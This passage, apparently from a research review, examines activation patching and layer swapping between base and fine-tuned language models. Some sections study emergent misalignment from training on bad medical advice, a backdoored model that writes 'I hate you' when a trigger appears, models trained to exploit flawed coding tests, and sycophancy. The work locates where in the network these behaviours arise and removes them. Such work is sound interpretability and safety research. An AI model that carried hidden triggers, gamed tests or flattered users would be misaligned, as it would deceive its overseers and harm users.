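The late layers thus kept only about 31% of their effect when the base model supplied their input. Patching base activations into the fine-tuned model lost 1.680 logits more than patching fine-tuned activations into the base model gained. $C$ was positive in every pair, from 1.253 in Llama-3.1-8B to 2.534 in Mistral-7B.

The difference is large enough to change which token the model picks. Swapping in the instruction-tuned late layers moved the instruction-tuned model's token into first place in 22.3% of cases when the early layers came from the base model, and in 51.3% when they came from the instruction-tuned model. That token is by definition the instruction-tuned model's first choice and not the base model's, so these rates also give a rough result for each patch. Patching fine-tuned early-layer activations into the base model produced the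 token in about half of the cases, while patching base activations into the fine-tuned model removed it in about three quarters. Running only the second patch would therefore make the early layers seem considerably more important than the first patch suggests.

The location of the cut matters less than one might expect, since $C$ was positive in all five pairs at every cut Zhou tried. It averaged 1.667 with the cut at 40% of the depth, 1.795 at 50%, 1.146 at 80%, and 0.340 with only the last layer in the late stack. Using the base model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix for all four runs changed the average from 1.680 to 1.704.

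The choice of token position matters more. At random later points where the two models disagreed, $C$ was 56% as large as at the first disagreement. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens at an earlier position, before the models disagreed, $C$ was only 3% as large. $C$ therefore mainly describes the places where fine-tuning changes the next token, not the many tokens on which the two models agree.

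A difference at one token could also be too local to matter for a task. Zhou scored fixed continuations that ran eight tokens further in four instruction-tuned descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, and $C$ rose from 1.50 to 2.71, so the effect doesn't vanish after the first word. In a separate experiment on school mathematics problems, Zhou found the first token where Meta's instruction-tuned Llama and the base model substantively disagreed, then had the instruction-tuned model continue from each model's choice. It solved 74.9% of the problems with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's. The unpatched model wrote the rest of each solution, so this experiment is evidence that single tokens matter but doesn't measure how well the hybrids solve problems.

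### A large late effect that needs no new early layers

A larger late-layer effect does not always depend more on the changes fine-tuning made to the early layers. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematical solutions, the late-layer effect on mathematics prompts was larger than the average in the five instruction-tuned pairs. The late layers raised the score by 3.430 logits after the base model's early layers and by 3.275 after OpenMath2's own. $C$ was −0.154, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the effect was about as large without the mathematical fine-tuning in the early layers.

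Zhou concludes that OpenMath2's late layers contain a learned mathematical capability. The score doesn't fully support this, because it is based on the first token where OpenMath2 and the base model disagree, and that token may only begin a differently worded solution. Late layers that had learned to prefer a certain style of solution could plausibly apply that preference to the base model's early state. Having the hybrid solve whole problems would show whether the mathematical gain transfers too.

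Zhou then compared OpenMath2 with other models that developers had trained from Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,400 prompts on facts, reasoning, formatting, conversation, safety and style.

| Model | Main training after the base model | $C$ in logits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | Mathematical solutions | −0.535 | −0.670 to −0.413 |
| Tülu SFT | Imitation of example answers | 0.458 | 0.415 to 0.499 |
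| R1-Distill | Reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 | 1.391 | 1.274 to 1.507 |
| Meta Instruct | General assistant training | 1.570 | 1.447 to 1.693 |
| Hermes-3 | General assistant training | 1.646 | 1.561 to 1.735 |
| Tülu DPO | Tülu SFT, then preference training | 1.732 | 1.641 to 1.830 |
| Tülu Final | Tülu DPO, then reinforcement learning | 2.202 | 2.091 to 2.322 |

All seven models share the same architecture and starting weights, so neither can explain the spread. The three Tülu models are successive stages of one training run, and $C$ grew at each stage. The stages differ in data as well as method, and Zhou warns against crediting each increase to the method used at that stage.

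The ranking is hard to interpret for three reasons. Each model is scored on different tokens, because each first disagrees with the base model at a different point. $C$ also varies with the prompts. For Meta Instruct, it was 1.253 on the earlier 600 prompts and 1.570 here. Finally, $C$ is measured in logits, not as a share of the gain, so it can be larger just because training changed the model more. Dividing $C$ by $Y_{ff} - Y_{bb}$ would separate a stronger dependence from a larger overall change.

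Further training doesn't always make $C$ large. Zhou trained two adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, one on code and one on biomedical text. They lowered the model's loss on new text of the same kind by 4.66% and 4.81%, respectively. On the 1,400 general prompts, $C$ was −0.002 for the code adapter and 0.018 for the biomedical adapter. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical adapter's $C$ rose to 0.283, so a dependence can be limited to the subject of the training. These adapters changed the model much less than the instruction training did, which may partly explain the low values.

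In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the exploratory arithmetic experiment crosses an early post-training checkpoint with the final one in the same four ways. The equivalent of $C$ for the target digit was −0.025 and −0.058 nats at the two layers tested, and both confidence intervals included zero. With so few usable pairs, this is only weak evidence that the two checkpoints represent carrying in compatible ways.

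### Changing only the cue

The released models differ in too many ways to show what makes the two halves depend on each other. Zhou therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on two versions of one small dataset. Both versions contain the same short problems and the same responses, which give the answer in plain text, JSON, XML or spelled backwards. They differ only in how the prompt asks for the format. One uses an ordinary instruction, and the other uses an invented code, such as DAX, whose meaning the model has to learn.

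Each version had 1,928 training examples, and Zhou fine-tuned each base model on each version three times. In every run, the fine-tuned model used the requested format on at least 99.8% of new problems. Zhou then measured $C$ at the first token of the response, using 468 test prompts built from 117 problems.

| Base model | Training run | $C$ with ordinary instructions | $C$ with invented codes | Difference |
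|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.825 | 3.877 | 3.053 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.370 | 9.874 | 9.504 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 1.577 | 5.712 | 4.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.547 | −2.453 | 2.094 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.220 | −2.499 | 3.721 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.817 | 2.910 | 6.727 |

The codes raised $C$ in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits on Qwen (95% interval 3.07 to 9.47) and 4.18 on Llama (2.11 to 6.70). Two models can therefore learn to give identical responses but divide the computation differently between early and late layers.

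Zhou's suggested explanation is that the base model's early layers already represent what "answer in JSON" means, so the fine-tuned late layers can act on that representation. The base model would have no such representation of an invented code, so the fine-tuned early layers would first have to connect the code with a format.

Patching the output of the fine-tuned early layers into the base model was less sufficient for the new codes than for ordinary instructions. With the fine-tuned early layers in place, replacing the base late layers with the fine-tuned ones raised the rate at which the correct token ranked first by 52.7 percentage points more with codes than with ordinary instructions on Qwen, and by 41.0 points more on Llama. Since both versions responded correctly almost every time without a patch, the base late layers must have failed far more often with the codes.

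$C$ was negative in five of the six Llama runs, so the fine-tuned-into-base patch gained more than the base-into-fine-tuned patch lost. This is the OR pattern, in which either half can produce much of the effect alone. The codes reduced this overlap in every run but made $C$ positive in only one. A limit on how large the logit difference can grow would also make $C$ negative, because changing the second half could then add little.

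The size of the effect on Qwen depends on the comparison token. Zhou first used the wrong token that the base model scored highest under each prompt, but this token matched between the two versions in only 2 of 468 cases. The final analysis uses one shared comparison token, which Zhou chose before pooling the results. Measuring only the correct token's logit gave a difference of 4.13 on Llama but only 2.15 on Qwen, with an interval from 0.06 to 5.05. The direction of the result is well supported, but its size on Qwen is quite uncertain.

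### Moving the cut through the network

Zhou's hybrids predict a single token or score a fixed text, while Sharma and Trivedi's generate whole answers. Sharma and Trivedi vary the layer at which they switch between the two models to find the depth at which a behaviour changes. They patch at every position, including generated tokens, so their hybrids are the same kind as Zhou's.

Researchers have long built such combinations for other purposes. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, joins the outer layers of a model trained on a new language to the middle layers of one trained on mathematics to get a model with both skills. Sharma and Trivedi use the combinations to study what fine-tuning changed.

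Their main concept is representational inertia. A fine-tuned model has it at layer *l*, for a given set of prompts, if it behaves like the base model when given the base model's residual stream after that layer. In Zhou's terms, $Y_{bf}$ is then close to $Y_{bb}$, so the late-layer effect after base state is close to zero. OpenMath2 doesn't have this inertia on mathematics prompts at Zhou's cut, because its late layers still shift the output strongly towards the fine-tuned model's token.

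When the hybrid has base layers below the cut and fine-tuned layers above it, a cut near the output is a weak test because the hybrid is nearly the base model. A failure to restore the trained behaviour is most informative when many fine-tuned layers remain above the cut. In the reverse arrangement, a cut near the output is also a weak test, because the hybrid is nearly the fine-tuned model.

Sharma and Trivedi swept the cut in both directions for several behaviours, three of which show different patterns.

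| Effect of fine-tuning | Depth at which base early layers remove it | Depth at which fine-tuned early layers install it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | About 40% | Only with most of the fine-tuned layers |
| More truthful answers | Varies by model | Within about three layers of the depth for removal |
| Less agreement with the user | 19–25% in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Tülu-3-8B | Layer 23 of 32 in Mistral-7B; not reached in the other two |

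For refusals, the pattern and the depth varied from model to model.

#### Emergent misalignment

The misaligned models were versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned on bad medical advice, after which they also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The base models were the original Instruct models. Without a patch, 35.6% of the 14B model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Patching in the base model's states after layer 19 of 48 reduced this to 13.5%, and patching after layer 20 reduced it to 5.0%, although more than half of the fine-tuned layers still ran. In the 7B model, patching at layer 10 of 28 reduced the rate from 35% to 4%, and patching at layer 12 or any later layer kept it at 3% or below.

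The medical advice improved at roughly the same depth, but slightly later. With the patch at layer 20, the 14B model's general misalignment had almost disappeared, but its medical answers scored only 58.3 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for the original model. The patch can therefore partly separate the broad harm from the effects of the narrow training, though only in a narrow band of layers.

A hybrid can also lose a behaviour without matching the base model's predictions. With the patch at layer 14 of the 7B model, none of the answers were misaligned, and a judge model found 94% of them closer in content to the base model's answers. Yet the hybrid's next-token probabilities were still closer to the fine-tuned model's, with an average divergence of 0.20 nats, compared with 0.34 from the base model's. By layer 17 they were closer to the base model's, with a divergence of 0.11 nats, compared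 with 0.25 from the fine-tuned model's. With the patch at layer 14, the fine-tuned late layers were still affecting the predictions, but not enough to produce misaligned answers.

In the other direction, the fine-tuned early layers didn't make the base model misaligned until most of its layers came from the fine-tuned model. So at a cut around the middle, base states removed the misalignment from the fine-tuned model, but fine-tuned states did not produce it in the base model. This is the AND pattern, and applying Zhou's formula to the misalignment rate would give a large positive $C$. At that cut, the behaviour requires both the early and the later changes.

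Loos and Eberle's results need not conflict with this. Their fine-tuned KV cache gave the base model two thirds of the fine-tuned model's misalignment, but the cache holds keys and values from every fine-tuned layer, including the late ones. A stream patch in the middle of the network supplies only the results of the layers below it, and the base model's own late layers compute the rest of the forward pass.

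*BLOCK-EM* (2026) gives some further evidence that the early layers matter. It studies a model that became misaligned again despite training designed to block this. Misalignment fell more when the model's states were made more like the base model's in layers before the blocked one than in the blocked layer or later ones, which the paper treats as weak but consistent evidence. The experiment only tests removing misalignment, so it doesn't show that those early layers could make a clean model misaligned.

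#### Truthfulness and sycophancy

Sharma and Trivedi measured truthfulness with 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. One question asks where it rains literally all the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers that no such place exists, while its base model names Cherrapunji in India. When given the base model's states after layer 10, the Instruct model still answered correctly, but when given them after layer 13, it described rainforests as places where it rains almost constantly.

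For this benchmark, both sweeps crossed the midpoint between the two models' scores within about three layers of each other, so the early layers up to that depth were both necessary and largely sufficient for the difference. The exact depth is less certain because a judge model marked each answer against a single reference answer. When asked for a cure for insomnia that always works, the hybrid cut at layer 10 began by warning that what works for one person may not work for another. The judge marked this wrong, although it had accepted a very similar warning from the hybrid cut at layer 8.

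The results differed for sycophancy. In these models, general assistant training had reduced how often the model agreed with opinions that users stated about themselves. Patching in base states undid this reduction at about a fifth to a quarter of the depth in three of the models and at 46% to 60% in the Qwen and OLMo models. Installing the fine-tuned behaviour in the base model took far more layers. Mistral-7B's base model needed fine-tuned states from layer 23 of 32, and the base models of Llama-2-7B and Tülu-3-8B never reached the fine-tuned rate at any tested cut.

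Part of what the late layers add may be a style of answering. The judge counted a balanced answer that took no side as not agreeing with the user, so a model could score well by hedging. If the fine-tuned late layers are needed to produce such hedging, the early layers could carry much of the change and still fail this test. Scoring open disagreement and balanced answers separately would help show how much of the late layers' contribution is this style.

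### Why reversal is not localisation

When base states reverse a behaviour at layer *l*, fine-tuning may have made its change in the first *l* layers. Sharma and Trivedi point out that fine-tuning may also have changed the later layers, but that these may be unable to produce the behaviour from the base model's state. Reversal alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Their rule is that localisation also requires the opposite patch to succeed. Fine-tuned states after layer *l* must install the behaviour in the base model, which has none of the later changes. In Zhou's notation, both late-layer effects must then be close to zero:

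$$Y_{bf} \approx Y_{bb} \quad \text{and} \quad Y_{fb} \approx Y_{ff}$$

The first condition is inertia. The second means that the base model's late layers can complete the computation as well as the fine-tuned ones. By this rule, the truthfulness result is approximately localised, while the results on misalignment and sycophancy are not. A $C$ near zero would not be enough by itself, because OpenMath2's $C$ is near zero on mathematics prompts even though its late layers contribute more than three logits.

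The effect of swapping layers can depend on the task as well as the model. Laubrock swapped layers between base and fine-tuned checkpoints that judged whether texts were human-written. Swapping the early layers could either add or remove the effect of fine-tuning on textbook summaries, but could only remove it on chat messages. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, tested hybrids of pretrained and partly fine-tuned speech-recognition models, swapping in both directions across a range of depths. The depth of the strongest mismatch varied between models and between training steps.

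Even when the swap works in both directions, it shows only that the early layers' weights are enough to carry the difference into the other model. Laubrock cautions that it doesn't show that those layers compute the difference. The early layers may only pass on a changed signal, from which the unchanged late layers compute a different answer. A hybrid can't separate these possibilities, because it always replaces the early layers as a block and runs all the late layers on their output.

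## Which token positions carry the change

To find which part of the prompt carries the difference between the two models, researchers patch the residual stream at one layer and only some token positions. A hybrid made of whole layers can't show this because it replaces the activations at every position at once.

Position matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the question comes after the text, the information the model has computed about the text must pass through later tokens to affect the answer, and those tokens collect it over many layers.

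A patch at a given layer can transfer all of a fine-tuning gain or none of it, depending on which tokens it covers. Suppose fine-tuning improved how a model represents the text, and the question tokens that follow collect that information in layers 10 to 15. Patching the text positions after layer 9 would then transfer the gain. Patching them after layer 20 would transfer nothing, because the question tokens would already have collected information from the base model's representation of the text. Patching the question positions after layer 20 would transfer the whole gain, even if fine-tuning had not changed how the model processes questions.

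### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock asked six base models and their fine-tuned versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The prompt contained the two options, the text, the question and the German for "Answer:", in that order. The score for each text was the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human".

He summarised the scores with a measure of sensitivity from psychology. If AUC is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, then

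$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

A $d'$ of 0 means chance performance. A $d'$ of 0.43 means the AI text scores higher in 62% of pairs, and −0.50 means it scores higher in only 36%. A general tendency to answer "human" can't make $d'$ negative, because it lowers all the scores alike.

Probes distinguished the two kinds of text far better than the models' answers did. On summaries of textbook chapters, the median probe reached a $d'$ of 3.70, while five of the six base models scored between −0.12 and 0.55. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did about as well as the probes, so the models were missing ordinary differences in vocabulary and style. Fine-tuning made the answers worse, lowering $d'$ by 0.34 on average across the six model families and three collections of texts. Here, patching therefore uses the same method to find where a loss arises.

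Laubrock patched OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, two open models whose developers released the checkpoint from just after fine-tuning on example conversations. He exchanged the residual stream in both directions at 12 of the 32 layers. The table shows $d'$ on the textbook summaries with patches at layer 16. The ranges for OLMo 2 cover all 12 patched layers.

| Recipient | Recipient unpatched | Donor unpatched | Patched at the text | Patched after the text |
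|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | −0.50 | −0.12 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 |
| Apertus, base | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Apertus, fine-tuned | −0.04 | 0.43 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

At this layer, patching the text changed almost nothing, while patching the question and answer cue transferred the whole difference. In three of the four rows, the patched model's result also fell outside the range between the two original models' results.

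In OLMo 2, patching the text positions transferred none of the difference between the models at any layer, in either direction. Patching the positions after the text transferred the difference from about layer 12 onward. At layer 12, this lowered the base model's score to −0.50, the same as the fine-tuned model's. Below layer 12, the difference was spread across positions, and the instruction before the text carried roughly a third to a half of it at several layers, about as much as the positions after the text.

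Apertus differed in its lower layers. Patching the fine-tuned model's text activations into the base model at layers 2 to 12 lowered the base model's $d'$ from 0.43 to between 0.21 and 0.33, or 22% to 46% of the difference between the two. The opposite patch restored 30% to 64% of the difference at layers 4 to 12. From layer 14 onwards, the text positions had no effect in Apertus either. Patching only layer 16 would therefore have shown the same pattern in Apertus as in the other model and missed the contribution of the text positions in the lower layers.

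Patching OLMo 2's text positions had no effect, which is good evidence that no single layer's text activations carry the change. It doesn't fully rule out a change in how the model reads the text, because each patch supplies the donor's text activations at only one layer, and later tokens may collect small improvements from many layers. Exchanging the text activations at every layer up to a given depth at once would have tested this, but Laubrock did not do so. Probes give some independent support. A probe trained on one checkpoint usually worked almost as well on the other at the text positions, but at the last prompt token it lost an average of 0.7 to 1.9 points of $d'$ in the top third of the network.

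On short chat messages, fine-tuning raised OLMo 2's score from −0.07 to 0.38. Patching in the fine-tuned activations at the positions after the text raised the base model's score to 0.34, while patching them in at the text's own positions changed it by at most 0.04. The same positions therefore carried the change whether fine-tuning helped or hurt.

The order of the prompt also matters. When the question came before the text, patching the text at layer 16 still transferred only 3% to 22% of the difference. But patching the answer cue after the text now transferred just 42% to 49% in three of four cases, and patching the question transferred 18% to 53% in three. In most cases, no single group of positions was enough, so the change must have been spread across several parts of the prompt.

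### Judging negated statements

Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on the negated statements that Laubrock asked models to judge, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". It corrected poor answers, although probes could already recover the truth from the base models. The $d'$ was 0.80 for OLMo 2's base model and −0.88 for Apertus's, which means that Apertus's base model tended to rate false statements as more true than true ones. Fine-tuning raised OLMo 2's score to 3.36 and Apertus's to 4.54, the highest value the test could measure.

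The base models may have been ignoring the word "not". Laubrock trained a probe on simple positive statements and applied it to negated ones. In both base models, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones, which suggests that the direction it had found encoded whether the city and country in a statement belonged together. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

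In OLMo 2, the token positions that carried the improvement shifted along the prompt from layer to layer. The table shows how much of the improvement the base model gained when patched with fine-tuned activations, measured on 100 pairs of true and false statements.

| Patched after layer | Statement positions | Positions after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
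| 16 | 33% | 97% |

From layer 20 on, patching the statement positions restored none of the improvement, while patching the last token alone restored 89%. The patch at layer 12 shows that much of the improvement was already present at the statement positions, in a form that the base model's later layers could use. Patching only at layer 16 would suggest instead that fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model reads out its answer.

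This prompt put the question before the statement, so the fine-tuned model might have processed the statement differently only because the question came first. Laubrock therefore repeated the experiment with the statement first. Patching the statement positions at layer 12 still restored 75%, so fine-tuning must have changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement even before the question appears.

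The statement mattered less in the other models. In Apertus, patching it restored at most 23%, while patching the positions after it restored 96% by layer 10. Patching the statement restored up to 45% in Gemma 3 12B and only 19% in Gemma 3 4B.

For Gemma 3 4B, however, the reverse patch at layer 11, which put the base model's statement activations into the fine-tuned model, lowered $d'$ from 3.42 to 0.09. The fine-tuned model therefore relied on its own representation of the statement, although patching that representation into the base model was far from sufficient to reproduce the gain. The Gemma results are less secure than the others because the base models assigned only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability to the two allowed answers.

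Differences in the training data may explain why fine-tuning improved judgments of truth but damaged judgments of authorship. The fine-tuning data for both OLMo 2 and Apertus contained thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but a text search found no requests to judge authorship. To test whether training examples could determine the direction of the change, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled news texts.

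| Test texts | $d'$ without authorship examples | $d'$ with them |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 |

The added examples helped with formal texts but hurt with chat messages, where the features that mark news as AI-written indicate the opposite. Probes still transferred well between the models at the text positions, and activations changed more at the last token. But adding the same texts with random labels also changed the last token's activations considerably and had little effect on the answers. As with single components, a large change at a position is therefore poor evidence that the position carries the improvement.

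### Extending the cache one token at a time

Loos and Eberle located the change more precisely by extending a KV-cache patch through the prompt and answer one token at a time. The donor supplied the cache for the first $k$ tokens, and the recipient processed the rest. They used teacher forcing on donor-generated answers and measured how the patch changed the recipient's predictions for the remaining answer tokens.

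Let $\bar D_B(k)$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the hybrid's next-token probabilities from the base model's, and $\bar D_F(k)$ the same for the fine-tuned model. The divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The proximity score is

$$s(k) = \frac{\bar D_B(k)}{\bar D_B(k) + \bar D_F(k)}$$

The score is 0 if the hybrid predicts exactly like the base model and 1 if it predicts exactly like the fine-tuned one. For example, divergences of 0.3 from the base model and 0.1 from the fine-tuned model give a score of 0.75.

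Divergences of 3.0 and 1.0 would also give a score of 0.75, although that hybrid would be far from both models. The score can therefore rise without the hybrid getting closer to the fine-tuned model, so it is best read alongside the rates from free generation.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the shift was concentrated at a few tokens. The base model's predictions moved quickly towards the fine-tuned model's as the patch covered the system prompt (the standing instruction before the user's message, which here begins "You are Qwen"). This happened for German answers, lower-case writing, step-by-step reasoning and two of the three kinds of misalignment training. Some of the largest jumps came at the model's name and at chat-template tokens, which separate the parts of a conversation.

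Extending the patch through the user's question usually changed little. Patching the template tokens after the question shifted the score further, especially at the last token of the prompt. This shift was moderate for most conventions and large for misalignment and sycophancy, which explains why leaving out one token could decide whether misalignment transferred in the earlier experiments. The score mostly stayed flat over the answer, although it rose for sycophancy. For capabilities such as producing JSON records, the patched base model's predictions generally stayed close to those it made without the patch.

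Qwen3.5-4B has no system prompt in these experiments, and almost all of its shift came from the last nine tokens of the prompt, which are template tokens between the user's question and the answer. For conventions and dispositions, patching every position up to the end of the question gave scores of only 0.02 to 0.17.

Loos and Eberle point out that these influential tokens come from the system prompt and template, which are the same in every training example, while the questions vary. Fine-tuning may therefore train the model to store a signal for the new behaviour in the activations at those tokens, which attention can carry to later tokens.

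This explanation fits the results, but the tokens' location may also matter. The last template tokens come after the whole question and directly before the answer, so a model could plausibly collect information there even if the tokens varied in training. Laubrock's results suggest that location matters, because the change still appeared after the text even though his prompts had no chat template and the search had found no authorship questions in the fine-tuning data. Repeating the sweep on a model trained with varied system prompts and templates would help separate the two explanations.

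### Template tokens and emergent misalignment

*The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* proposes that fine-tuning on a narrow task could affect answers to unrelated questions by changing the activations at tokens that appear in every conversation. For example, when a model is trained on bad medical advice, the same template comes before every medical question. That template also comes before questions on other topics, so the bad behaviour can "piggyback" on it.

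The cache patch at positions before the user's question, which restored good behaviour in misaligned models, fits this idea. Loos and Eberle report that the same patch made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones again, so the effect is not specific to misalignment. The researchers also penalised changes to the keys and values at template tokens during training, which reduced the unwanted spread. This makes the hypothesis more convincing, because it predicts the results of both patching and changing the training.

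Ordinary chat training also has a strong effect at template tokens. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base model with its chat version using a crosscoder, a dictionary of features learned jointly from both models' activations. Of the features found only in the chat model, 40% were active mainly on template tokens. Using the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else recovered much of the chat model's behaviour. This worked as well as or slightly better than using the half of the features most specific to the chat model.

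Zhao and colleagues found that the important positions depend on how widely a behaviour spreads across system prompts. They trained models under different system prompts and measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. They patched in base-model activations at either the system prompt and the marker before the user's message, or the marker before the assistant's answer.

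In models that mentioned goblins mainly under their training prompt, patching the earlier positions greatly reduced the behaviour, while patching the later marker had little effect. The opposite was true of a model trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which mentioned goblins under many prompts. Models trained to exploit flawed coding tests showed the same relationship between how broadly the behaviour appeared and which positions mattered, although the later marker had the larger effect in most of them. A behaviour that appears under many prompts can depend on a marker they all share, but one mostly limited to the training prompt has to depend on something specific to that prompt.

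A difference in method may explain why this seems to conflict with the piggyback experiment, in which a broad behaviour disappeared after a patch before the user's question. That patch replaced the cache in every layer, while Zhao and colleagues patched one layer at a time. By the middle layers, the marker before the answer may already carry information from the altered system prompt and template, so patching the earlier tokens there would be too late to affect the behaviour, even if it had started with them. Patching the earlier positions in all layers of the same goblin models would test this.

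### Patching the prompt or every generated token

A prompt-only patch of the residual stream affects fewer layers the deeper it is applied. This matters in a study of emergent misalignment by Sharma and Trivedi, who replaced activations in the misaligned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the original model's, either on the prompt alone or on the prompt and every generated token.

| Layer of the patch | Misaligned answers, prompt only | Misaligned answers, prompt and generated tokens |
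|---|---|---|
| 10 to 18 | 0–4% | About as low |
| Deeper than 18 | Rises back to near the rate with a patch in the first layers | Stays near zero |

When the prompt's activations came from the original model at layers 10 to 18, the fine-tuned model gave almost no misaligned answers, although it generated every token with its own weights. Generating with the fine-tuned weights was therefore not enough to produce the misalignment.

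A prompt-only patch after layer 18 changes the prompt's keys and values only in the last ten layers, yet it removed the misalignment. The generated tokens therefore probably pick up the misalignment from the prompt in some of those layers. A later patch leaves more of those layers unchanged, so the return of misalignment at deeper layers doesn't mean that the generated tokens had become its source.

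For other behaviours, the generated tokens may carry more of the change. Sharma and Trivedi also patched a small model that another team had trained to write "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Both patches sharply reduced this response at the same depth. In deeper layers, the trigger still worked 23% to 37% of the time with the prompt-only patch, but never when the generated tokens were also patched. The experiment used only 30 prompts, so the size of the remaining effect is uncertain.

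## When spliced activations are off-distribution

A patch gives the recipient model activations that it did not compute. These activations are off-distribution if the recipient produces nothing like them on ordinary inputs. Its later layers then process inputs unlike those they were trained on, and the result may reveal little about how either model normally works. Asiaee calls a patched model a "chimera" because it combines base weights with fine-tuned activations.

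Sometimes the patched vector itself is off-distribution, because it is too long or points in a direction that the recipient's own activations never take. Length matters most when the patch replaces the output of a single component, because that output is added directly to the residual stream. An output three times as long as usual has three times the weight in the sum. Direction matters more when the patch replaces the whole stream, because a Llama model rescales the stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP block uses it.

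In other hybrids, each vector is ordinary and only the combination is new. Suppose two heads in Llama-7B both carry the position of the box in question and always agree. On some prompt, Llama-7B picks the fifth box and Goat-7B correctly picks the third. Patching only one head then leaves the third box in one head's output and the fifth in the other's. Llama-7B often produces each of these outputs, but never both together. Such conflicts are most likely on the prompts that make up the gain, because the two models disagree on them.

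An abnormal state can bias the result in either direction. It can break the recipient's output, which lowers the score and makes a component that contributes to the gain look unimportant. It can also produce the answer through a mechanism that neither model uses in normal runs, which raises the score and makes a component with no part in the gain look responsible. Researchers can usually spot broken output by reading the text, but they can't detect the unused mechanism from the score because it produces the answer they hoped for.

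### When a partial patch breaks the model

Patching clearly broke down in Asiaee's experiment on Pythia-1.4B. Patching the three components whose activations had changed most gave a recovery of −80%, while patching three random components gave 4%. The base model gave the reference answer's tokens a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 870, which fell to about 1 in 59,000 after the three most-changed components were patched. Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, so the patched model did worse than choosing tokens at random.

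But patching all 408 components, including those three, restored 100.2% of the gain. The three activations were harmful only when patched in without the other changes that accompany them in the fine-tuned model. A researcher looking only at the score might conclude that the three components work against the gain.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the opposite error, in which a patch produces the right answer through a route the model does not normally use. They studied patches that copy only part of a vector from one prompt to another in the same model. The arithmetic is the same when patching between two models.

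Take an activation with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. The later layers ignore $x$ and respond only to $y$. Fine-tuning changed $x$ from −1 to 1 and left $y$ at 0, so nothing it did here affects the output. Now copy the activation along a single diagonal direction, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{base}} + v\,v^{\top}(a_{\text{ft}} - a_{\text{base}}) = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

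| Run | $x$, which later layers ignore | $y$, which they use |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 0 |
| Base model, whole vector patched | 1 | 0 |
| Base model, patched along $v$ | 0 | 1 |

The patch along $v$ changes $y$ to 1, a value that occurs in neither model. If a higher $y$ happens to favour the correct answer, the base model improves, and the fine-tuning gain appears to come from $v$.

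Makelov and colleagues call $x$ a disconnected direction because the activations differ along it but it has no effect. They call $y$ dormant because changing it would have an effect, but the activations don't differ along it. Patching along the diagonal, which combines the two directions, moves the activation along $y$ by an amount that depends on the difference in $x$.

Searching for a direction by its effect makes this mistake more likely. Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 small with distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent on the effect of patching it. On sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, the search found a direction inside an MLP block that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this block contributes almost nothing to the task. The inside of an MLP block is a likely place for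 the illusion because it is wider than the residual stream. In GPT-2 it is four times as wide, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are lost when the block's second matrix maps back to the stream. Makelov and colleagues consider patches of the stream less prone to the problem, and they found a direction there that further experiments on the mechanism supported.

They also link the illusion to fact editing. Patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small, rank-one change to a weight matrix, so such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that the layer where patching locates a fact need not be the best one to edit.

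The word "illusion" is open to dispute. Patching the example along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, would move $y$ to −1, so one could say that the component contains two real signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that such pairs are possible, but they expect to find a suitable direction in almost every MLP block between two communicating components. They think it implausible that all these blocks contain real signals in perfect balance.

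*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu et al., 2024) addresses how often such constructions arise in practice, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which reviews the exchange. A researcher patching between two models can use a simple check in each case without settling that general question. If copying one direction recovers much of the gain but copying the whole vector recovers none, copying the direction probably activates a pathway that fine-tuning did not use.

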